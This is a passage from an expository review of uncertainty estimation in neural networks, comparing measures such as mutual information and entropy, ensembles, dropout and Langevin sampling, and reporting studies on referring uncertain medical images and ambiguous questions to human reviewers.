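
Corruption raised both mutual information and average entropy, and both also tended to be higher when human disagreement was higher. In an overall comparison, mutual information scored 0.599 at detecting corruption and average entropy 0.587. The case for the rule therefore depends on modest differences in how strongly the two measures respond to each.

Inoshita and Ueno then mixed equal numbers of clean and corrupted images and set each threshold to reject 70% of the corrupted ones. A threshold on mutual information kept 18.0% of the ambiguous clean faces, and one on a single network's confidence kept 9.8%. Their finding that the method retains about 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces comes from this comparison.

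Both figures are low, since rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. The mutual information threshold rejected 82% of the ambiguous faces but a smaller share of the corrupted images it was meant to catch. On a summary measure of performance across all thresholds, mutual information scored 0.424 and single-network confidence 0.376, both below the 0.5 expected from random rejection. A small classifier trained to combine seven measures of uncertainty, including the standard deviation of the networks' top probabilities, scored 0.476 on types of corruption not seen in training.

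In this test, disagreement between networks was a stronger sign of an ambiguous face than of a corrupted one. This supports using disagreement to find ambiguous inputs, but it undermines the idea that high disagreement identifies unfamiliar inputs but not ambiguous ones.

### Questions with several right answers

The same problem arises with language models when a question has more than one correct answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that mutual information provides a guarantee about a prediction's error when there is one right answer, but not when there are several.

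Let p* be the true distribution over the possible answers and p̄ the predictive mean. Tomov and colleagues measure the error of p̄ as KL(p* ‖ p̄), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p̄ from p*. They call this epistemic uncertainty, although it measures how wrong the averaged prediction is rather than uncertainty about which model is right.

With a single right answer, the error is −log p̄(right answer), which is large when that answer gets a low probability. Mutual information is the entropy of p̄ minus an average entropy that can't be negative, so it can't exceed the entropy of p̄. If mutual information is high, the entropy of p̄ must be high too, so no answer, including the right one, has a probability close to 1, and the error must be substantial. For example, with two possible answers and a mutual information of one bit, p̄ has to be 50–50 and the error is exactly one bit. Low mutual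 information does not guarantee a small error, but it makes one likely if the models are accurate on average.

Suppose half the models are certain a digit is a 1 and half are certain it is a 7. Mutual information is again one bit, the maximum. If people who write this shape mean a 1 half the time, p* is also 50–50 and the error is zero. For any predictive mean, one possible true distribution matches it exactly and another is at least log K away from it, where K is the number of classes. The predictive mean alone is not enough to determine which of the two is the real one.

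The proof shows that high disagreement can accompany a perfect averaged prediction, but not how often this happens. In the example, every model is badly wrong and their errors happen to cancel out. Tomov and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with an ensemble of three language models from different developers. They measured how often mutual information correctly ranked two questions by the size of the error, where guessing would score 0.5.

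| Questions | Original models | Versions tuned to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (one right answer) | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| MAQA* (several right answers) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| AmbigQA* (several right answers) | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Other measures, including the entropy of a single model's repeated answers, also did much worse on the last two sets. They performed worse the more evenly the true probability was divided among the answers, and on the most evenly divided questions many ranked the errors in the wrong order more than half the time.

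The results depend on what counts as the true distribution. One question asks for an essential component of the "fire triangle", and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. Tomov and colleagues estimated the true probabilities from how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's key terms, which was 31, 32 and 25 times. Counts from other large text collections gave similar distributions. By this standard, a model that always answers "heat" is in error, although no well-informed person would mark it wrong. This differs from a smudged digit, where people may not know which answer is right. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that disagreement does not track errors in predicted frequencies, but weaker evidence about inputs whose correct class is in doubt.

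Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, avoided this difficulty by accepting any of the listed answers as correct. They found that measures of uncertainty predicted wrong answers better for unambiguous questions than for ambiguous ones. For example, the number of levels in Pac-Man can be given as 256, the total, or as 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. An error predictor based on the variety of a model's answers put the chance that the model's answer was wrong at 73.8%, while a version that also took account of ambiguity put it at almost zero.

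Their method first trains a classifier to estimate the probability a that a question is ambiguous. It then combines two error predictors, one trained for unambiguous questions (E₁) and one for ambiguous questions (E₂):

predicted error score = (1 − a) · E₁ + a · E₂

For one language model, Qwen3-14B, this raised semantic entropy's score from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy is a measure that groups a model's repeated answers by meaning. A score of 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 is perfect.

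Knowing about ambiguity may not explain the whole gain. The classifier learned from ambiguity labels supplied by people for AmbigQA and by a language model for TriviaQA. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues replaced the classifier's estimates with these labels, the scores rose only to 0.47 on AmbigQA and 0.67 on TriviaQA. The estimates seem to carry other useful information, perhaps because they express degrees of ambiguity, while the labels are only yes or no. Ambiguity was also hard to predict. For this model, the classifier scored about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the uncertainty measures came from repeated answers by one model, so the results apply more to uncertainty scores in general than to disagreement between sampled models.

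### Predicting human disagreement from votes

Training a model on how people voted is a more direct way to find inputs that divide people. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a model gives several answers equal probability, it may mean that people would be evenly divided among them, or that the prediction should not be trusted. A single set of probabilities can't express both, so the paper recommends using the predicted probabilities to represent how people would label an input, and a separate method to estimate whether the model is wrong.

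Wang, Li and Wang (2026) took this approach in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, using about 16,000 video clips, each with ten votes on which of seven expressions it showed. One part of their network predicts the entropy of the votes directly. Another outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible vote shares, and is trained to give the exact vote counts a high probability.

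Training on exact counts lets the network learn both the vote shares and how certain to be about them. Suppose ten people split 1, 2 and 7 among three expressions. Dirichlet distributions with parameters (1, 2, 7) and (10, 20, 70) both predict average shares of 10%, 20% and 70%, so a method that compares only shares can't choose between them. The second is much more concentrated around those shares and gives the actual counts a higher probability, so its training loss is lower, at 2.23 nats compared with 2.89 for the first.

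On clips held out from training, the direct prediction of vote entropy had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the actual vote entropy, compared with 0.45 for the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities and 0.38 for mutual information. Wang and colleagues calculated mutual information from the Dirichlet distribution of one network, so this was not a test of separately sampled models. When no film supplied clips for both training and testing, the correlation for the direct prediction fell only to 0.47.

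Training on annotators' votes also helped with text. Alies and colleagues trained a model on the full distribution of annotators' labels and obtained average correlations with human disagreement of between 0.29 and 0.375, compared with roughly 0.2 at best for ensembles trained on majority labels. But this method needs several votes for every training example, and most data sets record only one label.

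A model trained on votes can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Inoshita and Ueno trained one on the votes for their photographs, and its correlation with human disagreement was 0.671, slightly above the ensemble's 0.657. But it scored only 0.526 at detecting corrupted images, which is close to guessing. It could replace disagreement between models for finding ambiguous faces, but not for detecting images unlike the training data.

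Divided votes do not always mean that an input is ambiguous. Baan and colleagues point out that some annotators are careless, and that different groups may label the same input differently. If everyone in one group calls a message offensive and everyone in another calls it harmless, the votes look the same as if each person had been unsure.

### A split that depends on the model

As with the smudged digit in the postcode, extra information can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can therefore change from one classifier to another.

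Suppose a classifier measures only the bar at the top of a digit, and its training data include thousands of digits with bars of length 0.5, half of them 1s and half 7s. All its sampled models will give such a digit a probability close to 0.5. Their predictions barely differ and have high average entropy, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. Now suppose a second classifier also measures the slant of the stem, and that slant separates the two digits. With few training examples, its sampled models disagree about how to use the slant, so the uncertainty about the same image looks epistemic. With more examples, they become confident and agree.

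Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, give a mathematical version of this view. They argue that measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty follow from two choices: a class of models, and a loss function, which sets the penalty for a prediction. Draw a model q from the posterior, let it generate a label, and use the loss function to score the true distribution p against that label. With the usual logarithmic loss, the average penalty is

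average penalty = KL(q̄ ‖ p) + mutual information + average entropy of the models

where q̄ is the predictive mean. The first term measures how far the averaged prediction is from the truth, and calculating it requires knowing the truth. The other two require only the models. If the loss is the squared error instead, the same steps give the variance between the models and the average of p(1 − p), where p now stands for an individual model's probability, as in the law of total variance. On this account, mutual information and variance are answers to different questions about the same models, so it is no surprise that they sometimes rank inputs differently.

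On this view, a low spread with a high average entropy suggests that more examples of the same kind would do little to help this particular classifier. A person may still find the input easy. The clerk can see the slant of the stem even if the classifier measures only the bar, so whether to refer the digit depends partly on what the clerk can see that the classifier doesn't measure.

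## What experiments found when high-spread cases were referred

In a working system, a person would review every referred input, but most experiments omit this step. Instead, researchers rank the inputs in a labelled test set by some measure of uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain ones, and check whether the classifier does better on the rest. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, introduced this procedure for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that doctors look for in photographs of the back of the eye.

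The photographs came from a public competition, with 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing. Clinicians had graded each one from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage), and about 73% were grade 0. Leibig and colleagues trained one network to detect at least mild disease (grades 1 to 4) and another to detect at least moderate disease (grades 2 to 4). They used Monte Carlo dropout, running each test photograph through the network 100 times, which took less than a fifth of a second. They classified a photograph as diseased if its predictive mean was above 0.5, and they used the predictive spread to decide which photographs to refer. One photograph had a mean of 0.36 and a spread of 0.14, and the network correctly classified it as healthy. Another had a mean of 0.68 and a spread of 0.27, and the network wrongly classified it as diseased.

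On the mild-disease task, referring the 20% of photographs with the highest spread raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to 90%. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, also rose. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased photograph gets a higher probability of disease than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table also includes Messidor, a set of 1,200 photographs not used in training.

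| Photographs and task | None referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Competition, moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor, mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor, moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Britain's National Health Service expects screening to detect at least 85% of people with sight-threatening disease and to clear at least 80% of those without it. On Messidor, the networks met this standard without referring any images. On the competition photographs, some networks met it only after referring up to 20% of the images.

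### How to read a referral curve

A referral curve plots the classifier's accuracy on the remaining inputs against the share referred. Referring inputs at random gives a flat line, because the classifier is about as accurate on a random part of the test set as on the whole. A perfect ranking would put every error first, so a classifier that is wrong 13% of the time would reach 100% accuracy after referring 13% of its inputs.

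The result for mild disease lies between these limits. The network misclassified about 130 of every 1,000 photographs. After 200 were referred, about 80 errors remained among the other 800, so about 50 of the referred photographs had been misclassified. That error rate of 25% is roughly twice the average. A doctor would also have reviewed the other 150 referred photographs, which the network had classified correctly.

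Referring a few more inputs raises the curve whenever the classifier's error rate is higher on them than on the inputs that remain. Almost any score related to errors will therefore produce a rising curve, so beating random referral is easy. A harder baseline to beat is the confidence of a single ordinary network, which needs no sampling. With two classes, this means referring the inputs whose predicted probabilities are closest to 0.5.

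In the 2017 study, Leibig and colleagues tested this baseline by switching dropout off and ranking the photographs by the entropy of the network's single prediction. For mild disease, the AUC on the remaining photographs was lower than with random referral until about 30% had been referred. They concluded that their results depended on Bayesian methods, although one other network in the study, built by a competitor for the original contest, gave usable confidence scores without sampling.

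### Which photographs had a high spread

The disease grades made it possible to test whether predictions spread out near the class boundary. The boundary between healthy and diseased falls between grades 0 and 1 on the mild-disease task, and between grades 1 and 2 on the moderate-disease task. On both tasks, the two grades next to the boundary dominated the photographs with the highest spread. The mild-disease result is less convincing because grade 0 makes up 73% of all the photographs and would dominate almost any selection.

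The pattern held only at the top of the ranking. At a threshold of 0.1, which referred less than a quarter of the photographs, the mix of grades already resembled the whole data set. Yet performance kept improving until at least half of the photographs had gone. The spread was therefore also picking out errors among photographs whose grades were not next to the line. (A grade is only a rough guide to how close a photograph is to the boundary, since some grade 0 eyes look more like grade 1 than others do.)

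A second test compared the labels of each patient's two photographs, one per eye, which the network had seen only one at a time. Of the photographs labelled diseased, 5–10% came from patients whose other eye was labelled healthy. Leibig and colleagues argued that a doctor would want to examine such patients further, because their overall disease state is unclear. With a threshold of 0.2, nearly 20% of the referred photographs came from patients whose eyes had different labels, compared with about 8% of the retained ones.

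This is indirect evidence that the spread finds ambiguous inputs. One eye can be plainly diseased and the other plainly healthy, and then neither photograph is ambiguous. Patients with only one affected eye may also tend to have early disease, so the test could partly repeat the result for the grades. Even at this high threshold, more than 80% of the referred photographs came from patients for whom both eyes had the same label.

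The spread was less useful for finding unfamiliar inputs. Leibig and colleagues gave the networks 49,101 ordinary photographs of objects, animals and scenes. These had a higher average spread than the eye photographs, but many eye photographs also had a high spread, so a threshold could not reliably separate the two groups, especially on the mild-disease task. An autoencoder trained on one network's internal features did much better. It reconstructed the features of ordinary photographs noticeably worse than those of eye photographs, so the reconstruction error could serve as a warning.

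### Larger comparisons and a stronger baseline

*Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies, 24 of them on medical images, and found that Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method for estimating uncertainty. The studies reported their results too differently for the reviewers to combine them, so a fair comparison would require testing several methods on the same data.

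Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, provided a benchmark for the moderate-disease task. They trained nine networks for each method on the competition photographs from the United States, and also tested them on photographs taken in India with different equipment. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, added more methods and used a modern network about ten times as large. Their benchmark replaces the 2019 one, whose accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest.

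Both benchmarks ranked photographs by the entropy of the predictive mean instead of the predictive spread. The table shows the share of each method's errors that fell in the half of the photographs it referred, calculated from the average accuracies in the two papers. Random referral would catch 50% of the errors.

| Method | 2019, US | 2019, India | 2022, US | 2022, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
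| Single network | 56% | 52% | 82% | 55% |
| Variational approximation | 62% | 59% | 81% | 75% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 72% | 63% | 86% | 55% |
| Deep ensemble | 67% | 63% | 86% | 70% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 74% | 69% | 87% | 52% |

On the US photographs, the single network was barely better than random in 2019 but only four percentage points behind dropout in 2022. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues, 2022) also found that a single network ranked its errors well. When it referred half of the US photographs, its AUC on the rest rose from 0.950 to 0.974, while a dropout network's rose from 0.957 to 0.984. Jaskari and colleagues thought strong regularization, a training penalty on large parameter values, probably explained the difference from earlier studies.

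The 2017 baseline therefore did poorly at least partly because of the particular network used, and the case for sampling looks less decisive than it did then. In both 2022 studies, sampling still helped on familiar photographs, but it improved only slightly on a well-trained single network. Averaging the samples also made the predictions more accurate, so the comparison doesn't measure ranking alone.

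### Photographs from another country

The methods that worked best on US photographs did not always work best on Indian ones. In Band and colleagues' benchmark, the ensemble of dropout networks came first on US photographs but was little better than random on Indian ones. The variational approximation came last of the five methods in the US and first in India. In 2019 the dropout ensemble had been best in both countries. A team that chose a method by its referral curve on familiar photographs could therefore get almost no help from it after the cameras and patients changed.

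The usual measure of quality, AUC, did not predict this. Before any referral, every method in the 2022 benchmark had a higher AUC on the Indian photographs than on the US ones. But when the single network referred the half it was least sure about, its AUC on the remaining Indian photographs fell from 0.922 to 0.801, and after it had referred 70%, the AUC was 0.554. With dropout, the AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.874 and then to 0.653. Jaskari and colleagues saw the AUC fall for every method that they trained on US photographs and tested on Indian ones.

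Band and colleagues took the falling AUC to mean that, for most methods, referring cases by uncertainty was no better than referring them at random. But after half of the Indian photographs were referred, accuracy on the rest was higher for every method, by 0.4 percentage points for the ensemble of dropout networks and by 8 for the variational approximation.

Accuracy and AUC can move in opposite directions because referral changes the mix of inputs that remain. Suppose 100 photographs remain, 90 of them show disease, and the network gives all 100 a probability of disease above 0.95. Its accuracy is 90%, but if the ten healthy photographs are scattered at random through the ranking, its AUC is about 0.5. An accuracy curve alone would not show that the network can no longer tell healthy eyes from diseased ones among the cases it decides, so it helps to check how many inputs of each class remain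 at each point on the curve.

Uncertainty also failed to flag the Indian photographs as unfamiliar. Band and colleagues measured how well entropy separated them from the US ones, where 0.5 is again guessing. Dropout scored 0.376 and the deep ensemble 0.417. Both scores are below 0.5, so the Indian photographs tended to have lower entropy than the familiar US ones.

### Photographs of more severe disease

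Band and colleagues also trained networks without any photographs of severe or proliferative disease, the two highest grades, and then tested them on 3,524 such photographs. All of these eyes were diseased, so every error was a missed case.

| Method | Accuracy, none referred | Accuracy on the rest, half referred |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.4% | 93.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% |
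| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% |

Dropout clearly performed best, but the deep ensemble did worse than the single network after referral. Band and colleagues suggested that accounting for epistemic uncertainty can make referral more reliable. But the ensemble also accounts for it, so the result supports dropout on this task more than it supports sampling several models in general.

All these tests had only two classes. Jaskari and colleagues also tried the five grades that doctors use, with photographs from a Finnish hospital as well as the public sets. Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the grades, so an even split between grades 0 and 1 has the same entropy as one between grades 0 and 4, although confusing a healthy eye with the most advanced disease is a far worse mistake. On the hospital photographs, entropy helped with the two-class task but was unreliable for the five grades.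 A score based on the expected penalty for a grading error, with larger penalties for larger errors, worked better.

### When the average hides a dangerous class

With several classes, overall accuracy on the cases that aren't referred can rise even if referral doesn't improve results for the class that matters most. In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019) trained a dropout network on images of seven types of skin lesion and ranked its predictions by entropy. The network classified 83.6% of all test images correctly. Referring 25% of the images raised accuracy on the remaining images to 90%, and referring 40% raised it to 95%.

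Referral brought no benefit for melanoma. The network's uncertainty was not reliably higher for the melanomas it got wrong than for those it got right. The same was true of dermatofibroma, a harmless growth. Ordinary moles made up 67% of the 10,015 images in the collection, so the overall curve mostly reflects how well the system handled moles.

Referral may have failed to help with dermatofibroma because there were only 115 images of it. A shortage of images doesn't explain the failure for melanoma well, since melanoma had 1,113, more than any other type except moles. Referral also helped with blood vessel lesions, which had only 142 images.

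Mobiny and colleagues also estimated how well the network and a dermatologist would do together. If the system refers 40% of the images and is 95% accurate on the rest, a dermatologist who is right 80% of the time brings the combined accuracy to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89%. With a beginner who is right 60% of the time, it is 81%, which is lower than the network's accuracy on its own. Mobiny and colleagues assumed that dermatologists do as well on referred images as on others, but acknowledged that this may be too generous, since referred images may be harder for people too.

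### Which kind of uncertainty did the work

A rising curve shows that a score is higher for inputs that the classifier tends to get wrong. It doesn't show why the classifier gets them wrong. Suppose the post-office classifier reads 1,000 digits:

- It reads 95% of 800 ordinary digits correctly.
- It reads half of 100 smudged digits correctly. These are ambiguous.
- It reads half of 100 barred 7s correctly. These are unfamiliar to the classifier but clear to a clerk.

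The classifier makes 40 + 50 + 50 = 140 errors, so its accuracy is 86%. Using one measure of uncertainty might send the clerk all the smudged digits, and using another might send all the barred 7s. Either way, 90 errors remain among the other 900 digits, so accuracy on those is 90% and the two curves are the same at this point. But the clerk would correct all 50 errors among the barred 7s and could only guess at the smudged digits.

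The retinal studies can't show which of these cases is closer to what happened. Leibig and colleagues found that the entropy of the predictive mean worked about as well as the predictive spread for choosing photographs to refer. As Filos and colleagues note, this entropy is high both when the input is ambiguous and when the models have many possible explanations for it. Band and colleagues chose it because it captures both kinds of uncertainty, either of which can lead to an error. Their curves therefore support referral by total uncertainty but don't show how much the disagreement between models contributed.

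Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026) compared several uncertainty measures on the same cases in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*. They combined three existing programs that outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, on MRI scans. The programs differed in method and training data, and each gives a probability that each small cube of the scan belongs to the hippocampus. The researchers calculated the variance, the mutual information and the entropy of the average prediction across the three programs, then combined the values over the whole region. These are the same formulas used for samples from a posterior, though the programs are not such samples.

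The aim was to catch outlines that differed too much from an expert's. One definition of failure was an overlap score below 0.82, where 1 is an exact match. The researchers chose the thresholds on 30% of the cases and tested them on the other 70%. Entropy caught 91.7% of the failures, and 44.2% of the outlines it flagged were failures. Variance and mutual information each caught 83%, and about 35% of the outlines they flagged were failures.

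The gap was wider when failure meant that the outline's edge was off by more than 2.5 mm, by a measure that ignores the most extreme 5% of distances. Entropy then caught 88.9% of the failures, and the other two measures caught 55.6%. Entropy did better partly because it flagged more cases, but a larger share of its flags were also correct, which flagging more cases would not normally achieve. The hippocampus study had only 59 patients with expert outlines, eight of them with epilepsy, so a few cases could change these percentages considerably. The facial expression study also found that average entropy was a better guide to ambiguous faces than disagreement between networks.

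Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues estimate that even with the best measure, a clinician with 100 scans would have to inspect about 35 outlines, of which roughly 15 would be failures and 20 false alarms. Whether that saves time depends on how quickly the clinician can check and correct an outline compared with drawing one from scratch.

The researchers also compared scans of healthy adults keeping still with scans of the same people nodding their heads. All three measures tended to be higher for worse images, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.36, but they did not reliably separate good scans from medium ones. Blur makes the true edge of the hippocampus harder for anyone to see, which is aleatoric uncertainty. It may also make a scan unlike those the programs learned from, so programs with different training data may respond differently. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues therefore did not assign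 any of the three measures to either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

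## When sampled models agree and are wrong

A referral system sends people only the inputs on which its models disagree. If every sampled model makes the same mistake, the models agree and nobody reviews the result. This danger appeared in Mobiny and colleagues' skin-lesion test, where referral brought no benefit for melanoma. Agreement is good evidence for an answer only if the models had a real chance to disagree, and several features of training and sampling reduce that chance.

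### Mistakes that every model shares

Suppose the people who labelled the post office's training images mistook every 7 with a bar through its stem for a 1. Every sampled model learns the same error, because the posterior gives more probability to settings that fit the labels. Adding more images with the same wrong label reduces the spread between the models towards zero, but the error stays. A design shared by all the models can have a similar effect. For example, if the scanner's images are too coarse to show the bar, no model can use it.

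Models whose errors are only partly correlated can also agree more closely than their accuracy justifies. Suppose the error in each model's probability for an input has a standard deviation of 0.20, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.9. The expected variance between the models is (1 − 0.9) × 0.04 = 0.004, so their probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.06, less than a third of the typical error. Averaging more of these models hardly helps, because the error of the average has a standard deviation of at least √0.9 × 0.20 ≈ 0.19 however many there are.

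*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) reports such a shortfall in networks that replace slow engineering simulations. The networks predicted air pressure and friction on the surface of a car. Even for cars of the same body style as those in the training set, the spread had to be multiplied by 3.6 to 5.0 for Monte Carlo dropout, and by 2.6 to 3.4 for an ensemble of five, to match the size of the errors. The simulations always return the same answer for the same car, so randomness in the data can't explain the gap. For airflow over wing sections, the dropout spread needed only a small correction, so a factor that works for one task may not suit another.

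Training choices also affect how much the models differ. *JUCAL* lists batch size, learning rate, dropout rate and the penalty on large weights among these choices, and notes that engineers usually set them without considering disagreement. Too strong a penalty, for example, tends to make each ensemble member too unsure and the members too similar to each other.

### Samples that stay near one solution

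Even when very different models fit the training data, an approximate sampler may draw from only one group of them. Smith and Gal found signs of this in Monte Carlo dropout. They used an autoencoder to compress handwritten digits to two numbers each, so that every point on a flat map corresponded to an image. They then rebuilt the image at each point and ran it through a dropout network. The network's uncertainty looked reasonable close to the real digits. Farther away, the map had "holes" where the images were essentially nonsense but the network made very confident predictions, classifying one such image as a 2.

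Smith and Gal attributed the holes to the way dropout approximates the posterior. Like other variational methods, it minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence that heavily penalises placing probability on implausible parameter settings but only weakly penalises leaving out plausible ones. The approximation therefore tends to settle around one peak of the posterior, as does the method that gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution.

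An attacker can exploit this overconfidence. Smith and Gal made small changes to photographs of cats and dogs to fool a dropout network. One attack changed the network's answer 90% of the time. Mutual information scored 0.73 at telling the altered photographs from the rest, where guessing would score 0.5. The entropy of the predictive mean scored only 0.07, because the network was usually more certain about the altered photographs. For a weaker attack, mutual information scored 0.56. Attacks that push the predictive mean for a wrong class close to 1 also directly limit how much the sampled models can disagree.

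### Langevin sampling with a constant step

Welling and Teh's Langevin method requires step sizes that shrink towards zero, but most applications use a constant step, usually inversely proportional to the number of training examples. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018) proved in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* that with such a step, the samples do not approach the posterior as the data set grows.

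The method has two sources of randomness, and only the deliberate nudges have the right size. With N examples and a step size of c/N, each nudge has a variance of c/N. Choosing a random batch of n examples adds a variance of about c²v/(4n), where v measures how much the gradient varies between examples. As N grows, the variance of the nudges shrinks while the batch noise stays the same. With N = 50,000, n = 100 and cv = 1, the batch noise has 125 times the variance of the nudges.

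The sampler then behaves much like ordinary training with a constant step size. The posterior narrows as data accumulate, but the saved settings keep varying by an amount that depends on the step and batch sizes. The models may therefore disagree too much rather than too little. Their spread is still a poor measure of the uncertainty that remains given the data, and reviewers could spend time on familiar inputs.

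Smaller steps or larger batches reduce the problem. Another fix is to subtract from each example's gradient its value at a fixed reference solution, which cancels much of the batch noise. The proofs assume a posterior with a single peak, which neural networks don't have, so they show that the method can fail even on easy problems.

In a neural network, many changes to the parameters leave the predictions unchanged, so the best settings form connected sets instead of isolated points. Existing proofs that Langevin sampling reaches the whole posterior assume limits on how fast the gradient can grow. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that these limits fail even for deep linear networks, which have several layers but can compute only linear functions.

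They therefore tested only whether samplers correctly describe the region around one good solution. For deep linear networks, an exact formula gives the rate at which the volume of nearly optimal parameter settings shrinks as the permitted error gets smaller. The benchmark compares each sampler's estimate with this rate on networks with up to about 100 million parameters.

Plain Langevin sampling was accurate only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs also broke down numerically. Adding RMSProp preconditioning, which adjusts each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, made the sampler accurate over a wider range of step sizes. This version also failed obviously when the step was too large, which makes it easier to tune. But the benchmark does not measure how much the sampled models' predictions vary, and a sampler could describe the region around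 one solution perfectly while missing every other solution.

### How cheap samples compare with careful ones

To find out what the approximations miss, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), sampled from the posterior with far more computation than any practical system could use. Their method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, explores parameter settings by simulating the motion of a particle. It uses all the training data at every step, which avoids batch noise. Running on 512 specialised processors, it needed the equivalent of more than 60 million passes through the data to draw 720 samples for one image classifier.

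Deep ensembles and Langevin sampling were about as accurate as Hamiltonian sampling and used a fraction of the compute. But the ensemble's predictions were more confident than those of the Hamiltonian samples, and Langevin sampling with the larger of two step sizes gave less confident ones. A method that uses less compute can therefore be accurate and still produce the wrong amount of disagreement between models.

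Better sampling did not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either. The table shows how well several methods detected images from outside CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes used to train the networks. For the two sets of sampled models, the score uses the confidence of the averaged prediction, not the spread of the models' predictions.

| Unfamiliar images | Hamiltonian samples | Deep ensemble | Specialised detector |
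|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of other objects and animals | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| House numbers | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.991 |

The detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes. Its advantage was largest on house numbers, which look least like the training photographs. The Hamiltonian samples were consistently less accurate than the deep ensemble on photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Izmailov and colleagues could remove this weakness by sampling from an artificially narrowed posterior, but this reduces some of the variety that sampling is meant to provide.

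### Low spread far from the training data

The predictive spread uses only the models' probabilities for an input and doesn't compare that input with the training set. Models often disagree about unfamiliar inputs, but they can also agree.

Suppose a classifier's logit is a weighted sum of the input's features. For one input, the sampled models' logits have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the predictive spread is about 0.06. Multiplying every feature by ten takes the input far outside the training data and gives the logits a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. The models disagree ten times as much about the logit, but almost all give a probability close to 1, so the predictive spread falls to about 0.005.

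In the car study, Tangsali and colleagues trained on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and tested on two other body styles. The average spread was useless for distinguishing notchbacks, which have a separate boot, from fastbacks, with scores of 0.56 for the ensemble and 0.45 for dropout. This did little harm because errors on notchbacks were only 4–5% larger. Estate cars were easier to detect, with scores of 0.88 and 0.65, but their spread rose much less than their pressure errors. The ensemble's errors rose by 35% and its spread by 11%, while dropout's errors rose by 18% and its spread by 3%.

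### Disagreement that shrinks with larger networks

With exact posterior samples and a correct model, more training data can't increase mutual information on average. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, expected this, and also expected larger networks to disagree more because more parameters allow more ways to fit the same examples. Their experiments contradicted both expectations, though the second was less secure because changing a network's size also changes its prior over functions.

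In one experiment, ensembles of ten networks were trained on different numbers of CIFAR-10 photographs. Mutual information rose as the training set grew to about 1,000 photographs, then fell as it grew further. With very little training data, mutual information was about the same for photographs the ensemble classified correctly and those it got wrong, so it could not have been used to choose which ones to refer for human review.

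Fellaji and Pennerath varied the amount of training data and the width of a simpler kind of network. On handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for wide networks trained on few images, where Fellaji and Pennerath had expected it to be highest. They called this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole" and found it with both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout.

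In the hole, where large networks had little data, mutual information scored below 0.5 at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, so the networks disagreed less about the unfamiliar house numbers than about the familiar photographs. The same reversal occurred for small networks with plenty of data. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, because wider networks were generally more accurate than narrow ones trained on the same number of images. The training procedure may explain part of the effect. All the CIFAR-10 networks of this simpler kind made 200 passes through their data, so those with the fewest images probably also took the fewest training steps and may not have had time to diverge from one another.

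A possible explanation for the effect of width comes from Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. Take many independently trained models, sort them into groups of M, and average the predictions within each group. The variance between the group averages is only 1/M of the variance between single models, so groups of four have half the spread. The disagreement still exists, but it is now inside the groups. In symbols,

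total mutual information = mutual information between groups + average mutual information within groups

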